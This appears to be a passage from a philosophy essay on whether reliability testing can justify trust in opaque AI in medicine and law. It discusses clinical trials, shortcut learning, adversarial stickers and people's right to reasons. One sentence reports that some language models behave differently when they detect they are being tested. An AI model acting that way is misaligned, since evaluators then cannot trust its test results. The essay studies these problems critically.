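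The strategy from medicine comes from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who held that a drug alone is not a therapeutic agent. A molecule helps only at certain doses, on a certain schedule and in certain patients. Drug developers therefore spend years adjusting these conditions to find out where the drug works best and where it stops being useful. Kimmelman and London call the molecule together with this information an intervention ensemble. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for software and assess it in two stages.

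In the first stage, developers establish that the system does its job under stated conditions (*ensemble-reliability*). For the network that reads breast scans, they would have to specify who will use it, what equipment it needs and which scans they trained it on. They would also have to justify their measure of performance, since a threshold that misses fewer cancers usually raises more false alarms. Finally, they would have to say what the output is for, because testing a network as an aid to radiologists does not show that it is safe as a replacement for them.

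Then someone at another hospital has to compare its own conditions with the stated ones (*use-reliability*). If its scanners, patients and radiologists are similar enough, the hospital can expect similar results.

This is a better account than "run a trial", because it makes clear what a trial result is about. But it relies heavily on judging what is "similar enough". A doctor who wonders whether a drug tested on younger adults will suit a woman of eighty knows something about ageing kidneys, whereas a hospital with a different brand of scanner may have no idea whether the difference affects the network's performance. Ratti and Zuchowski also allow explanation tools into the ensemble, because these can reveal that a network has relied on irrelevant pixels. Their proposal therefore reduces the need for explanation but doesn't remove it.

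### The Swedish screening trial

The best example of such a trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), run within Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the interim safety results. Between April 2021 and July 2022, a computer randomly assigned 80,033 women to one of two groups after their scans.

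In the control group of 40,030 women, two radiologists read each scan without AI, which is normal practice there. In the other group, of 40,003, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on scans scoring 8 or more they could also see marks on suspicious areas. They always made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests. (Ratti and Zuchowski describe this group as having one human reader plus the AI, which leaves out the second reader for high-risk scans.)

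Radiologists with AI found 244 cancers, against 203 in the control group. The detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5), so the difference could just about have been due to chance. This analysis was meant to check that having fewer readers had not made screening unsafe, and the researchers had decided beforehand to count any detection rate above 3 per 1,000 as safe. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the control group's 83,231.

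Recruitment continued until the trial had 105,934 women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, found that the advantage in detection had grown to 338 cancers against 262, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The reduction in readings stayed at 44%.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some would never have caused any trouble. The main outcome of the trial was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final result in *The Lancet*:

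| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded, since 1.18 is below 1.20. They did not show that AI support lowers the rate, because the interval includes 1.

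The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs some care. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and 338 / (338 + 82) does come to 80.5%. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up later. The other 65 or so also raise the sensitivity. Some may be cancers that would have appeared after the follow-up ended, which could be valuable to find early, and others may be cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

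Most of the additional cancers were invasive, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes this to suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may well be right, but the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

Even so, this is roughly what London asked for. The researchers didn't explain any of the opaque system's scores. They compared the system with normal care and showed that it could spare radiologists nearly half their readings without a large rise in missed cancers.

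### Accuracy on simulated cases

Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, produced more dramatic results from a weaker kind of evidence. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as simulating a panel of clinical experts. It starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and eventually makes a diagnosis. The "patient" is a written case with a known diagnosis.

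According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

These differences are very large, and the emergency cases make it hard to dismiss them as mere skill at solving medical puzzles. They are good evidence that the system can diagnose written cases better than a physician working alone. But no patient's health depended on the answers, and hospital conditions are harder. Patients forget symptoms, test results arrive late, and a correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and someone acts in time. The physicians also had no specialist colleagues to consult, as most would with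 a baffling patient.

The Swedish trial's results were more modest, but it measured what happened to women who came for screening. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians'. That would test the system's accuracy under realistic conditions. To show that patients do better, researchers would also have to compare patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors don't.

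### Where software differs from drugs

Aspirin is the same molecule every year, but companies keep updating their software. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share hardly changed for interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). The update looks like an improvement, but the randomised trial in Sweden did not test it.

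Lång and colleagues anticipated this. They planned to store the trial's scans so that researchers could run later versions on them and compare the scores with what had happened to the women. This is a sensible and much cheaper substitute for a new trial every year. It can't show how radiologists would *respond* to the new scores, though, and their responses were part of what the trial tested. (Drugs are not perfectly stable either. An antibiotic can stop working because the bacteria have changed.)

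The result depended heavily on the radiologists. Their instructions were to recall every woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false positives. The system put 490 scans in this category, and the radiologists recalled 189 of the women. Nearly all of the sixteen radiologists had years of experience, and Lång and colleagues thought that differences between radiologists would probably matter more than technical differences between systems. They also warned that radiologists might come to rely on the AI too much if they learned that it was safe. The trial therefore supports a procedure carried out by people like these, and a hospital with inexperienced staff can't assume that the same software will give it the same results.

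This weakens the comparison with drugs less than it might seem, since a drug's benefits also depend on who prescribes it and to whom. But it does make "the AI passed a clinical trial" a misleading description of what happened in Sweden. As with drugs, an average benefit can still come with harm to some patients, such as a woman treated for a cancer that would never have troubled her.

A more important difference is that a drug has no outputs that can be true or false. A doctor can prescribe aspirin without having to judge any such output, but a model's mark on a scan suggests that something is there, and the radiologist has to decide whether to believe it. A randomised trial doesn't directly address that decision, because it compares two ways of doing things, and the better one can still be wrong most of the time. Process reliabilism requires a different quantity, the share of outputs that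 are true.

In the Swedish trial, 136 of the 490 scans (about 28%) that the system put in its highest-risk category led to a diagnosis of cancer at screening. A radiologist could justifiably believe that a woman with such a scan has a better than one-in-four chance of having cancer, but a belief that she has cancer would be wrong about seven times in ten. The 28% figure comes from counting results within the AI group, so the researchers could have obtained it without randomising anyone.

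## The objection that reliability cannot be known without looking inside

All the evidence from the Swedish trial came from outside the software. Alvarado doubts that such evidence is enough to establish reliability, as computational reliabilism claims. He argues that the warrant of good practices may not transfer to the product, that an artefact's reliability depends on features inside it, and that opacity hides where errors come from. If he is right, somebody has to look inside a system before anyone can know it is reliable.

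### From careful practice to a good product

The challenge about warrant concerns the practices that the theory appeals to. Suppose that the developers chose their data with care, experts reviewed the design, and other scientists debated the results. These are facts about what people did, and careful people can still build an unreliable network. So unless something connects the quality of the practices with the quality of the network, the practices give a radiologist no reason to believe the network's marks.

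A reliabilist can answer by separating what makes a system reliable from what shows that it is. Correct labels on the old scans help make the network reliable, because a network trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers. A validation study leaves the network's weights and accuracy unchanged, but it provides evidence of reliability by counting the network's own successes and failures. We therefore don't have to infer the network's reliability from the practices that produced it.

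Durán blurs this distinction by writing that indicators "confer" reliability. He says that they either have a property that confers it or are a means of conferring it, but avoids a strong metaphysical commitment to either view. The distinction matters because Alvarado's challenge is serious for practices that are supposed to make a system reliable but has little force against direct measurements of its performance.

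To infer that a product is good because it was made carefully, we need to know how often careful work has led to good products. Engineers have a long record of this for bridges. But Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that nobody has access to the many failed attempts to train reliable neural networks, so nobody can calculate the success rate.

A 2020 experiment by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google makes the inference look even weaker. They trained sets of networks with the same code on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. One set looked for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. These networks did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their results differed much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The practices behind the networks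 were identical, so those practices can't be a reason to trust one network more than another.

### Telescopes, simulations and experts

The premises of the objection about internal features are hard to deny. A thermometer is reliable because of its mercury and glass, and a neural network because of its weights. Computational reliabilism draws almost all of its evidence from other sources. It seems to follow that this evidence misses what makes the network reliable and can at best supplement an examination of the weights.

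But people can often tell that something is reliable without knowing what makes it reliable. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how the lenses in their telescopes magnified, and the optics of the day could not explain refraction, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH.

Both examples come from Duede, who thinks they don't help defend neural networks. On his account, instruments like these work because a physical process connects them with the world. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a charge that the device can detect. Once people have found the limits within which this happens, the process doesn't depend on them. A computer is physical too, but its physical processes only carry out the calculation and don't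 ensure that the calculation is a good guide to tumours.

A simulation is more like a network, since it also works by calculation. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but its makers know which equations they put in, which approximation methods they used and when those methods apply. People also know the arithmetic of a trained network, but they don't know which general principles, if any, it implements, so they can't say when those principles hold.

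The remaining option is to trust a network as we trust an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has published a proof and reviewers have checked it. Duede accepts this, but only because someone in the chain has examined the proof. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them in this way. Explanation tools estimate how an output would change if the input were slightly different, which is not how scientists normally learn a colleague's reasons.

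Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on deep learning, but that this justification is of a new kind that philosophers have yet to describe. He expects it to come from experiments on the networks themselves.

His argument about experts seems the weakest of these. Mathematicians state their reasons more fully than almost anyone. A radiologist who spots a tumour is more like the bird-watcher who can't say how she recognised a flycatcher, and the radiologist's colleagues rely on her largely because she has been right before.

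The contrast with telescopes is also less sharp than Duede makes it. In 1610 Martin Horky saw Galileo demonstrate a telescope in Bologna, and wrote to Kepler that it worked wonders on earth but showed things falsely when pointed at the sky. Horky was wrong, but his worry was reasonable. The telescope had proved reliable for things that people could walk up to and check, and Galileo was now using it on things they couldn't. It worked by a physical process, but nobody understood that process well enough to settle the question. It helped a great deal that other people saw the same moons around Jupiter through other telescopes.

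A telescope's user, however, can notice most of the changes that disrupt it, such as fog or a scratched lens, while a network may be disrupted by a change that no human would notice or think relevant. It is therefore much harder to find out from the outside where a network stops being reliable. This conclusion is weaker than Duede's, but the difficulty is enough to cause trouble in hospitals.

### An instrument that nobody can answer for

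Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, bases another objection on the trust scientists place in other people. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Many philosophers of science think this is acceptable only where there is trust, in a demanding sense that applies only to agents who can answer for what they do. Instruments fit this view because somebody understands them, so a biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it. But nobody can fully grasp how a large neural network reaches its results. So, Koskinen argues, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it, and scientists who rely on it do so blindly.

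Koskinen directly criticizes Durán and Formanek, granting that they describe well how scientists use opaque systems but objecting that they do not distinguish trust from reliance or ask who is responsible. Treating the scientist and the network as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both, would require her to notice when the network made a mistake. She would probably notice if it classified a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss a less obvious error.

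A reliabilist can concede part of this objection, because computational reliabilism was never meant to supply everything that trust requires. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* analyses trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as responsibility, commitment or goodwill, and discusses computational reliabilism only as a basis for the reliance.

Responsibility also probably doesn't require fully understanding how a model works. A drug company can answer for a drug whose mechanism it doesn't know. Its duties are to run honest trials, report harms and say who should not take the drug, and the makers of the network that reads breast scans could accept similar duties. Outsiders can share the responsibility. Schmidt and Blatt describe KIARA, a project that develops robots to explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the AI components,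 and a police officer who sends in the robot cannot check their work. Schmidt and Blatt think that people in this position need independent certifiers. A certifier who approves a robot without testing whether it can open doors has betrayed the officer's trust in exactly Koskinen's sense, whether or not anyone could have traced the robot's computations.

Koskinen also makes a point about values that is harder to answer. Instruments have decisions built into them, and some of these involve values, such as which kind of mistake is worse. In an ordinary instrument a person made those decisions, but in a trained network, training settles some of them without anyone deciding. The network might miss more cancers in women with dense breast tissue while raising fewer false alarms in everyone else. Testers could discover this by reporting results for each group separately, and the company could then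 decide whether to accept the trade-off and answer for that decision. But if nobody thinks to check that group, the trade-off remains without anyone having taken responsibility for it.

Defenders of opaque systems sometimes reply that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen answers that what went on in a researcher's head doesn't matter in science, because the researcher has to offer a public justification that others can examine. A network's claim may have no such justification. This is only partly true, because a validation study is public and others can examine it. But the study justifies a claim about the network's reliability and adds no independent evidence about the tissue in a particular scan.

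### Errors without a visible source

Alvarado (2021) had already argued in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity does not come from people's limitations, such as a lack of skill or poor practice. His challenge about errors is that every system makes mistakes, and to predict where else it will fail, one has to know what caused the failures seen so far. In an opaque system, nobody can trace a failure to its cause. Testers can therefore find out how often the system failed in their test, but not how it will do elsewhere.

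Exhaustive testing cannot answer this objection because a program can have too many paths to test. A program with 100 yes-or-no branches can have up to 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that tested a billion paths per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses, shows how an error can go unnoticed despite a good record. Its makers reused software from an older machine, the Therac-20, which had caused no such accidents. The Therac-20 turned out to have one of the same faults, but its hardware safeguards, which the makers left out of the Therac-25, prevented overdoses. The older machine's good record depended on these safeguards as well as the software, but nobody realised this because nobody knew about the fault.

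But people found the fault without having to read the code. After two patients received overdoses at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the clinic's physicist and the machine's operator kept trying until they reproduced the malfunction, which appeared when the operator corrected an entry on the screen very quickly. The manufacturer did have to read the code to repair the fault.

So Alvarado's premise that one needs to know the cause of past failures is too strong. Knowing the *conditions* under which a system fails can be enough to judge its reliability, and testers can sometimes discover these without tracing the failures to their cause. But they have to try the right conditions. Before the accidents, nobody had thought to test what happened when a skilled operator typed fast.

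### Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

Duede denies that a model's test record can justify relying on it, partly because data in many fields have fat tails. Extreme cases then turn up much more often than a bell curve would suggest, and a test set may miss many kinds of them. This is less of a problem than it sounds if one only wants to know the average accuracy. Each answer is either right or wrong. So if testers draw *n* cases at random from those the system will meet, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

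P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

however strange the cases are. With 10,000 of them, there is at most a 5% chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The inequality no longer applies under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained or tested on. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then deployed at many. Hornischer cites a definition of robustness as the relative stability of one thing (such as accuracy in use) when something else changes (such as the mix of patients).

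A simple example shows why two models with the same score can differ in robustness. Suppose the technicians at one hospital usually stick a small metal marker on the skin near any lump they can feel, and that the marker shows up on the scan. In 95% of the hospital's test scans, marker and cancer go together, meaning that both are present or both are absent. Network E judges by the edge of the mass and is right 95% of the time, whatever the marker suggests. Network M just looks for the marker. If *s* is the share of scans in which marker and cancer go together, then

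accuracy of E = 0.95s + 0.95(1 − s) = 0.95

accuracy of M = 1 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = s

At this hospital *s* is 0.95, and both networks score 95%. At another hospital, half the women have markers for reasons unrelated to cancer, such as moles and old scars, and *s* is 0.5. Network E still scores 95% there, but M does no better than chance.

Training wouldn't favour E over M, because it selects for correct answers and both networks give the same number. Which network emerges may depend on the random starting numbers. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and it probably made their retina networks differ on the new camera.

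Testing more scans from the first hospital in the same way would not help, since both scores would settle at 95%. Testers could instead sort the scans by whether the marker was misleading. Out of 10,000 scans, it would be misleading in about 500, and E would get around 475 of these right while M got none. So testers could tell the networks apart without looking inside either, if they suspected the marker. If marker and cancer *always* went together at the first hospital, sorting wouldn't work, and the testers would need scans from elsewhere or would have to erase the markers from some of their scans.

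### Chest X-rays and sepsis alerts

The metal marker is invented, but something very similar happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many groups trained networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays and reported excellent accuracy. In a 2021 paper, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington examined how such networks made their predictions. They trained networks on the sort of data these groups had used, in which X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from different collections than X-rays of other people. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-back images from the same collections but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

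The networks had learned shortcuts, much as Bowyer and colleagues' mugshot classifier did. DeGrave and colleagues used explanation tools to look for these shortcuts and found that the networks responded to features such as the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters radiographers add to mark left and right. When they moved some of these features from one image to another, the networks' outputs changed accordingly.

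Researchers discovered that the networks did badly elsewhere by testing them on X-rays from other hospitals, without having to look inside them. A review led by Michael Roberts at the University of Cambridge, also from 2021, suggests that researchers rarely met even ordinary standards. It identified 2,212 papers on using machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest images, and 62 of them passed its quality checks. The reviewers judged none of the models in those 62 papers fit for clinical use.

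DeGrave and colleagues argued, however, that testing at other hospitals is not sufficient, because a shortcut may work there as well. Hospitals everywhere X-ray very ill patients in bed, for example, which affects how their shoulders appear, and a network that responded to this could look accurate at every hospital. A strict reliabilist might not mind, since a shortcut that works nearly everywhere is reliable. But the doctor already knows that her patient is in bed, and the network would tend to give the same verdict on a patient in bed with heart failure. Testers could expose the problem by comparing bedridden patients only with one another, without looking inside the network. Someone has to think of that comparison, though, and looking at what the network responds to is one way to get the idea.

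The other failure involved a sepsis warning model that hundreds of hospitals had already adopted. Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems, offered the model to its customers and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. When Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, they reported an AUC of 0.63.

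| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with at least one alert | 6,971 |
| Stays with both | 843 |
| Share of sepsis cases that the alerts caught | 33% |
| Share of alerts that were followed by sepsis | 12% |

Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one who developed sepsis, and would still have missed two-thirds of the cases.

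Timing seems to explain much of the difference from Epic's figures. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. A score that goes up once a patient is visibly ill makes a model look accurate but gives doctors little warning. Another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, reported in 2024 that the model did hardly better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, which doctors usually do because they already suspect an infection.

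Better outside testing eventually caught this failure. The Michigan researchers needed only the scores, the patients' records and a sensible rule about when a warning is early enough. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is basically a weighted sum, so it was not essentially opaque. Outsiders couldn't see it because Epic treated it as a trade secret. But inspecting it might have revealed the problem sooner. *STAT* later reported that the inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and many physicians would have guessed from this that the scores partly reflected their colleagues' suspicions. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

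Today's systems are far more capable than those in the two cases above, but shortcuts remain a problem. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on medical benchmarks, some of which require interpreting an image. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image, and trivial changes in wording could make them switch answers. Here too the researchers found the weakness by changing the questions, without looking inside the models. Some language models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

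How much a hospital should worry about this depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that higher stakes require both stricter validation from outside and more transparency about a model's inferences. The X-ray networks are a reason to ask for both, while the sepsis model is mainly a reason to ask for stricter validation.

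### Inputs made to deceive

The misleading features in these cases got into the data by accident, but people can also add them on purpose. Koskinen describes a sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2017. It looks to people like a small round jumble of psychedelic colours. When someone prints it and places it next to another object, image classifiers label the image a toaster, more or less regardless of the lighting, the camera angle and whatever else is in the picture. Brown and colleagues think it works because classifiers learn to detect the most salient item in a scene, and the sticker is more salient to them than any real object.

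Hornischer treats such attacks as artificial distribution shifts. They differ from a change of hospital because an opponent chooses the shift. Ordinary accuracy is an average over the inputs *x* that a system happens to meet:

average over x of c(x)

where c(x) is 1 if the system is right about *x* and 0 if it is wrong. An attacker who can make any change δ from some permitted set will look for the one that does the most damage, so the relevant quantity becomes

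average over x of [the lowest value of c(x + δ)]

A classifier might score 0.96 on the first measure and 0 on the second. This happens if every picture it classifies correctly has at least one permitted change that would make the classifier get it wrong. Testing on ordinary photographs, however many, would not reveal the difference, because they don't contain the sticker.

Robustness analysis, one of the four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek listed, is especially vulnerable to adversarial stickers. It relies on agreement between different models, but the same sticker fools different classifiers, so they can all agree on a wrong label, such as "toaster" for a banana. Schmidt and Blatt, drawing on Pawlowski and Barman (2025), argue that adversarial attacks cause problems for all four sources, and that securing reliability may require an expanded robustness analysis that never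 really ends. Developers can test for a known sticker and train against it, but an attacker can then design another.

A reliabilist can reply that no system has to be reliable for every possible input. Buijsman (2023) argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that an AI system may be reliable over a substantial local range of inputs even if it is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs, and that reliabilists should not use the wider measure. This argument is reasonable for the breast scans, since few people have a motive to doctor them, but less convincing for software that screens luggage or detects fraud, because some of the people who supply the inputs want it to fail.

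The sticker also complicates the choice between testing a model from outside and looking inside it. Brown and colleagues used the weights of several classifiers to search for a pattern that would fool them, and the result also fooled a classifier whose weights they had not used. Access to the weights gave them a much better test, but they still could not say for certain why the sticker worked. Safety testers could search for weaknesses in the same way if the company let them use the weights, even if nobody could explain what the weights mean.

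## The objection that people are owed reasons

Smart and colleagues hold that reliability is not enough to justify using a system's output to keep someone in prison, even if testers have done everything these critics ask for and the system has proved reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

When judges, doctors and bank managers make important decisions, they must follow rules about how to decide, and the people affected can usually object. Smart and colleagues think a decision that relies on a model should meet the same standard, so new information or a better argument must be able to overturn it, and someone must be able to show how it fits the circumstances. They therefore want institutions to put a "wrapper" of human processes around the model's outputs, designed and tested with these requirements in mind.

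The proposal is sensible, but their diagnosis seems slightly off. They write that a prisoner can't put extenuating circumstances to a risk model *because* the model is opaque. But if the risk score were a sum of six numbers printed on a card, everyone could see how it worked, and it still wouldn't take account of the job the prisoner had just found. A judge, on the other hand, can listen to the prisoner and set aside a score from a model that nobody understands. The prisoner needs someone who will listen and has the power to change the decision. The wrapper also depends on this, since it leaves the model as opaque as before.

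A reliabilist can accept all of this, because computational reliabilism is a theory of what to believe. It remains unclear how well the process around a model's output can work if nobody can explain the output itself. The answer depends on what people need reasons for.

### What people do with reasons

People sometimes want reasons so that they can find a mistake in their own case. In 2016 a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, after the risk-assessment program COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, reported that he found a wrong answer to one of the questions in his assessment. But the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he couldn't show how much the wrong answer had affected his score. A published accuracy figure would not have helped him, since it would have been the same whether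 or not his own answers were correct.

Checking the facts behind a decision is not always enough to contest it, because a decision can be unfair even if all those facts are correct. Suppose a bank refuses a soldier a loan because she has moved house four times in three years. She did move, but the army sent her, and her moves are not evidence of whether she pays her bills. She can make that argument only if she knows that moving house counted against her.

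People may be owed reasons even when the decision is right. Suppose an oracle is never wrong about who will reoffend. A prisoner would have no mistake to find and nothing to gain from an appeal. Many people would still think the parole board owes him reasons, because it is holding him by force and ought to answer to him for it. Greater reliability would not meet this demand. The strength of the demand depends on the setting. A woman with a suspected tumour mostly wants the right diagnosis, and an accurate test that nobody can explain does not obviously insult her, because the hospital is offering her a service rather than exercising power over her.

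Smart and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which found that people apply ideas of justice to algorithmic decisions much as they do to human ones. Whether an explanation helped them judge a decision's fairness depended on how and when they received it.

### NarxCare and the patient's word

In July 2020 a Michigan woman with endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, went into hospital with severe pain. The journalist Maia Szalavitz told her story in *Wired* in 2021, calling her Kathryn. A few days into her stay, a member of staff told her she would get no more opioids and mentioned some high scores in her chart. After she left, her gynaecologist's practice wrote that it would no longer treat her, and cited a report from NarxCare.

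NarxCare is a commercial system that doctors and pharmacists in much of the United States use to judge whether a patient might be misusing drugs. It uses state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs to give each patient scores from 0 to 999. The scores rise when a patient gets such drugs from many prescribers and pharmacies. The company behind it has insisted that the scores should not replace a doctor's judgement.

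Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation. Vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives for her sick pets, and the database listed these prescriptions under her name. Her records therefore looked like those of someone collecting drugs from one prescriber after another.

Nobody needed to understand the scoring formula to discover this. NarxCare reports list prescriptions as well as scores, and a doctor who had gone through the list with Kathryn would probably have noticed that some were written by vets. A reliabilist can add that the system lacked an obvious check on its data. But neither point explains what was wrong with how people treated her.

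Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, gives an account of that wrong based on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice. A doctor does this if he dismisses a woman's symptoms because he thinks women complain too much. A doctor who uses a risk score may have no such prejudice, but he gives the score more credibility than the patient by default. When the two conflict, he dismisses what she tells him and withholds the drug. Pozzi argues that relying on the score in this way can devalue her testimony whether or not the score is accurate in her case.

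*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, which Pozzi wrote with Durán, describes NarxCare as mediating the doctor's trust in the patient. The paper also points out that distrust involves moral criticism as well as a lack of trust, which helps explain why a high score can be so hurtful. A distrusted patient has in effect been accused of lying to get drugs, and she may not know what the evidence is.

Still, doctors have to weigh what patients tell them against other evidence. If a man denies drinking and a blood test finds alcohol, his doctor doesn't wrong him by believing the test. A machine's output can likewise sometimes outweigh a patient's word, so Pozzi's argument is more convincing as a criticism of letting it do so by default. When a patient says she doesn't misuse drugs, her word and the score are evidence on the same question, and the score may well be the better evidence. But if she says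 the drugs were for her pets, she is giving the doctor a reason to think the score describes the wrong patient. Her score is then nearly worthless, however reliable such scores usually are. A doctor who uses the score to decide whether to listen to her may never find this out.

Pozzi also sees a case of what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, which affects people who lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of their experience or to get others to understand it. On Pozzi's account, doctors can come to take their idea of a risky patient from a system like NarxCare, without anyone overseeing the definition. Someone who sees several specialists about a complicated illness may then look like someone hunting for drugs, and her doctor, who can't tell how the score was produced, is badly placed to defend her. Opacity matters more here because a list of prescriptions can reveal an error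 in one patient's record but not that the score is unfair to a whole group of patients.

### Are human decisions any less opaque?

A suspicious doctor without a computer might have treated Kathryn no better. In 2019 John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. If we accept decisions from judges and doctors without knowing what really led to them, demanding more of a machine looks like a double standard.

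Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one experiment, which Smart and colleagues cite for another purpose, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to taste two jams and choose the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the jams and asked the shoppers to taste their choice again and explain it. They ran the same test with teas, which the shoppers smelled. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and many who missed a switch readily explained why they preferred the jam or tea they had just rejected.

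Zerilli and colleagues still think algorithms should be explained, in the same general way that people explain their own decisions. A judge who justifies a sentence talks about the seriousness of the crime, not what her neurons were doing. Similarly, an explanation of an algorithm's decision would cite the considerations that counted for and against someone, without describing the model's architecture.

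Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in reply. They argued that in some kinds of situation people should require more transparency from algorithms than from humans, and they drew out the implications for automated transport. One reason to require more there is that a car's mistakes can be harder to understand than a driver's. If a driver says she braked late because she took a pedestrian for a plastic bag, we know roughly what sort of mistake she made, because we make such mistakes ourselves. If a car's software classified the pedestrian as a plastic bag, the cause may be something that no human would notice. Every car with the same software may also repeat the mistake, so engineers have to find out how it happened.

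That is a good reason for engineers and regulators to demand more. It doesn't show that the person affected by a decision needs to know about the architecture, and Zerilli and colleagues seem closer to the truth about what she needs. A soldier who wants a loan has to know that her changes of address counted against her, not how many layers the network has.

But the comparison with humans overlooks that giving a reason publicly commits an official to it. A judge's stated reason may not be what really moved her, but a higher court can still decide that it was not a lawful ground, and the next defendant's lawyer can ask her to apply it consistently. Text that a computer generates to accompany a score commits nobody to anything unless a person adopts it. Human judges are also subject to appeals, published rules and possible dismissal, so someone who wants similar arrangements around a machine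 is asking for the same standard.

### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union has had to decide what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing the ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do to comply.

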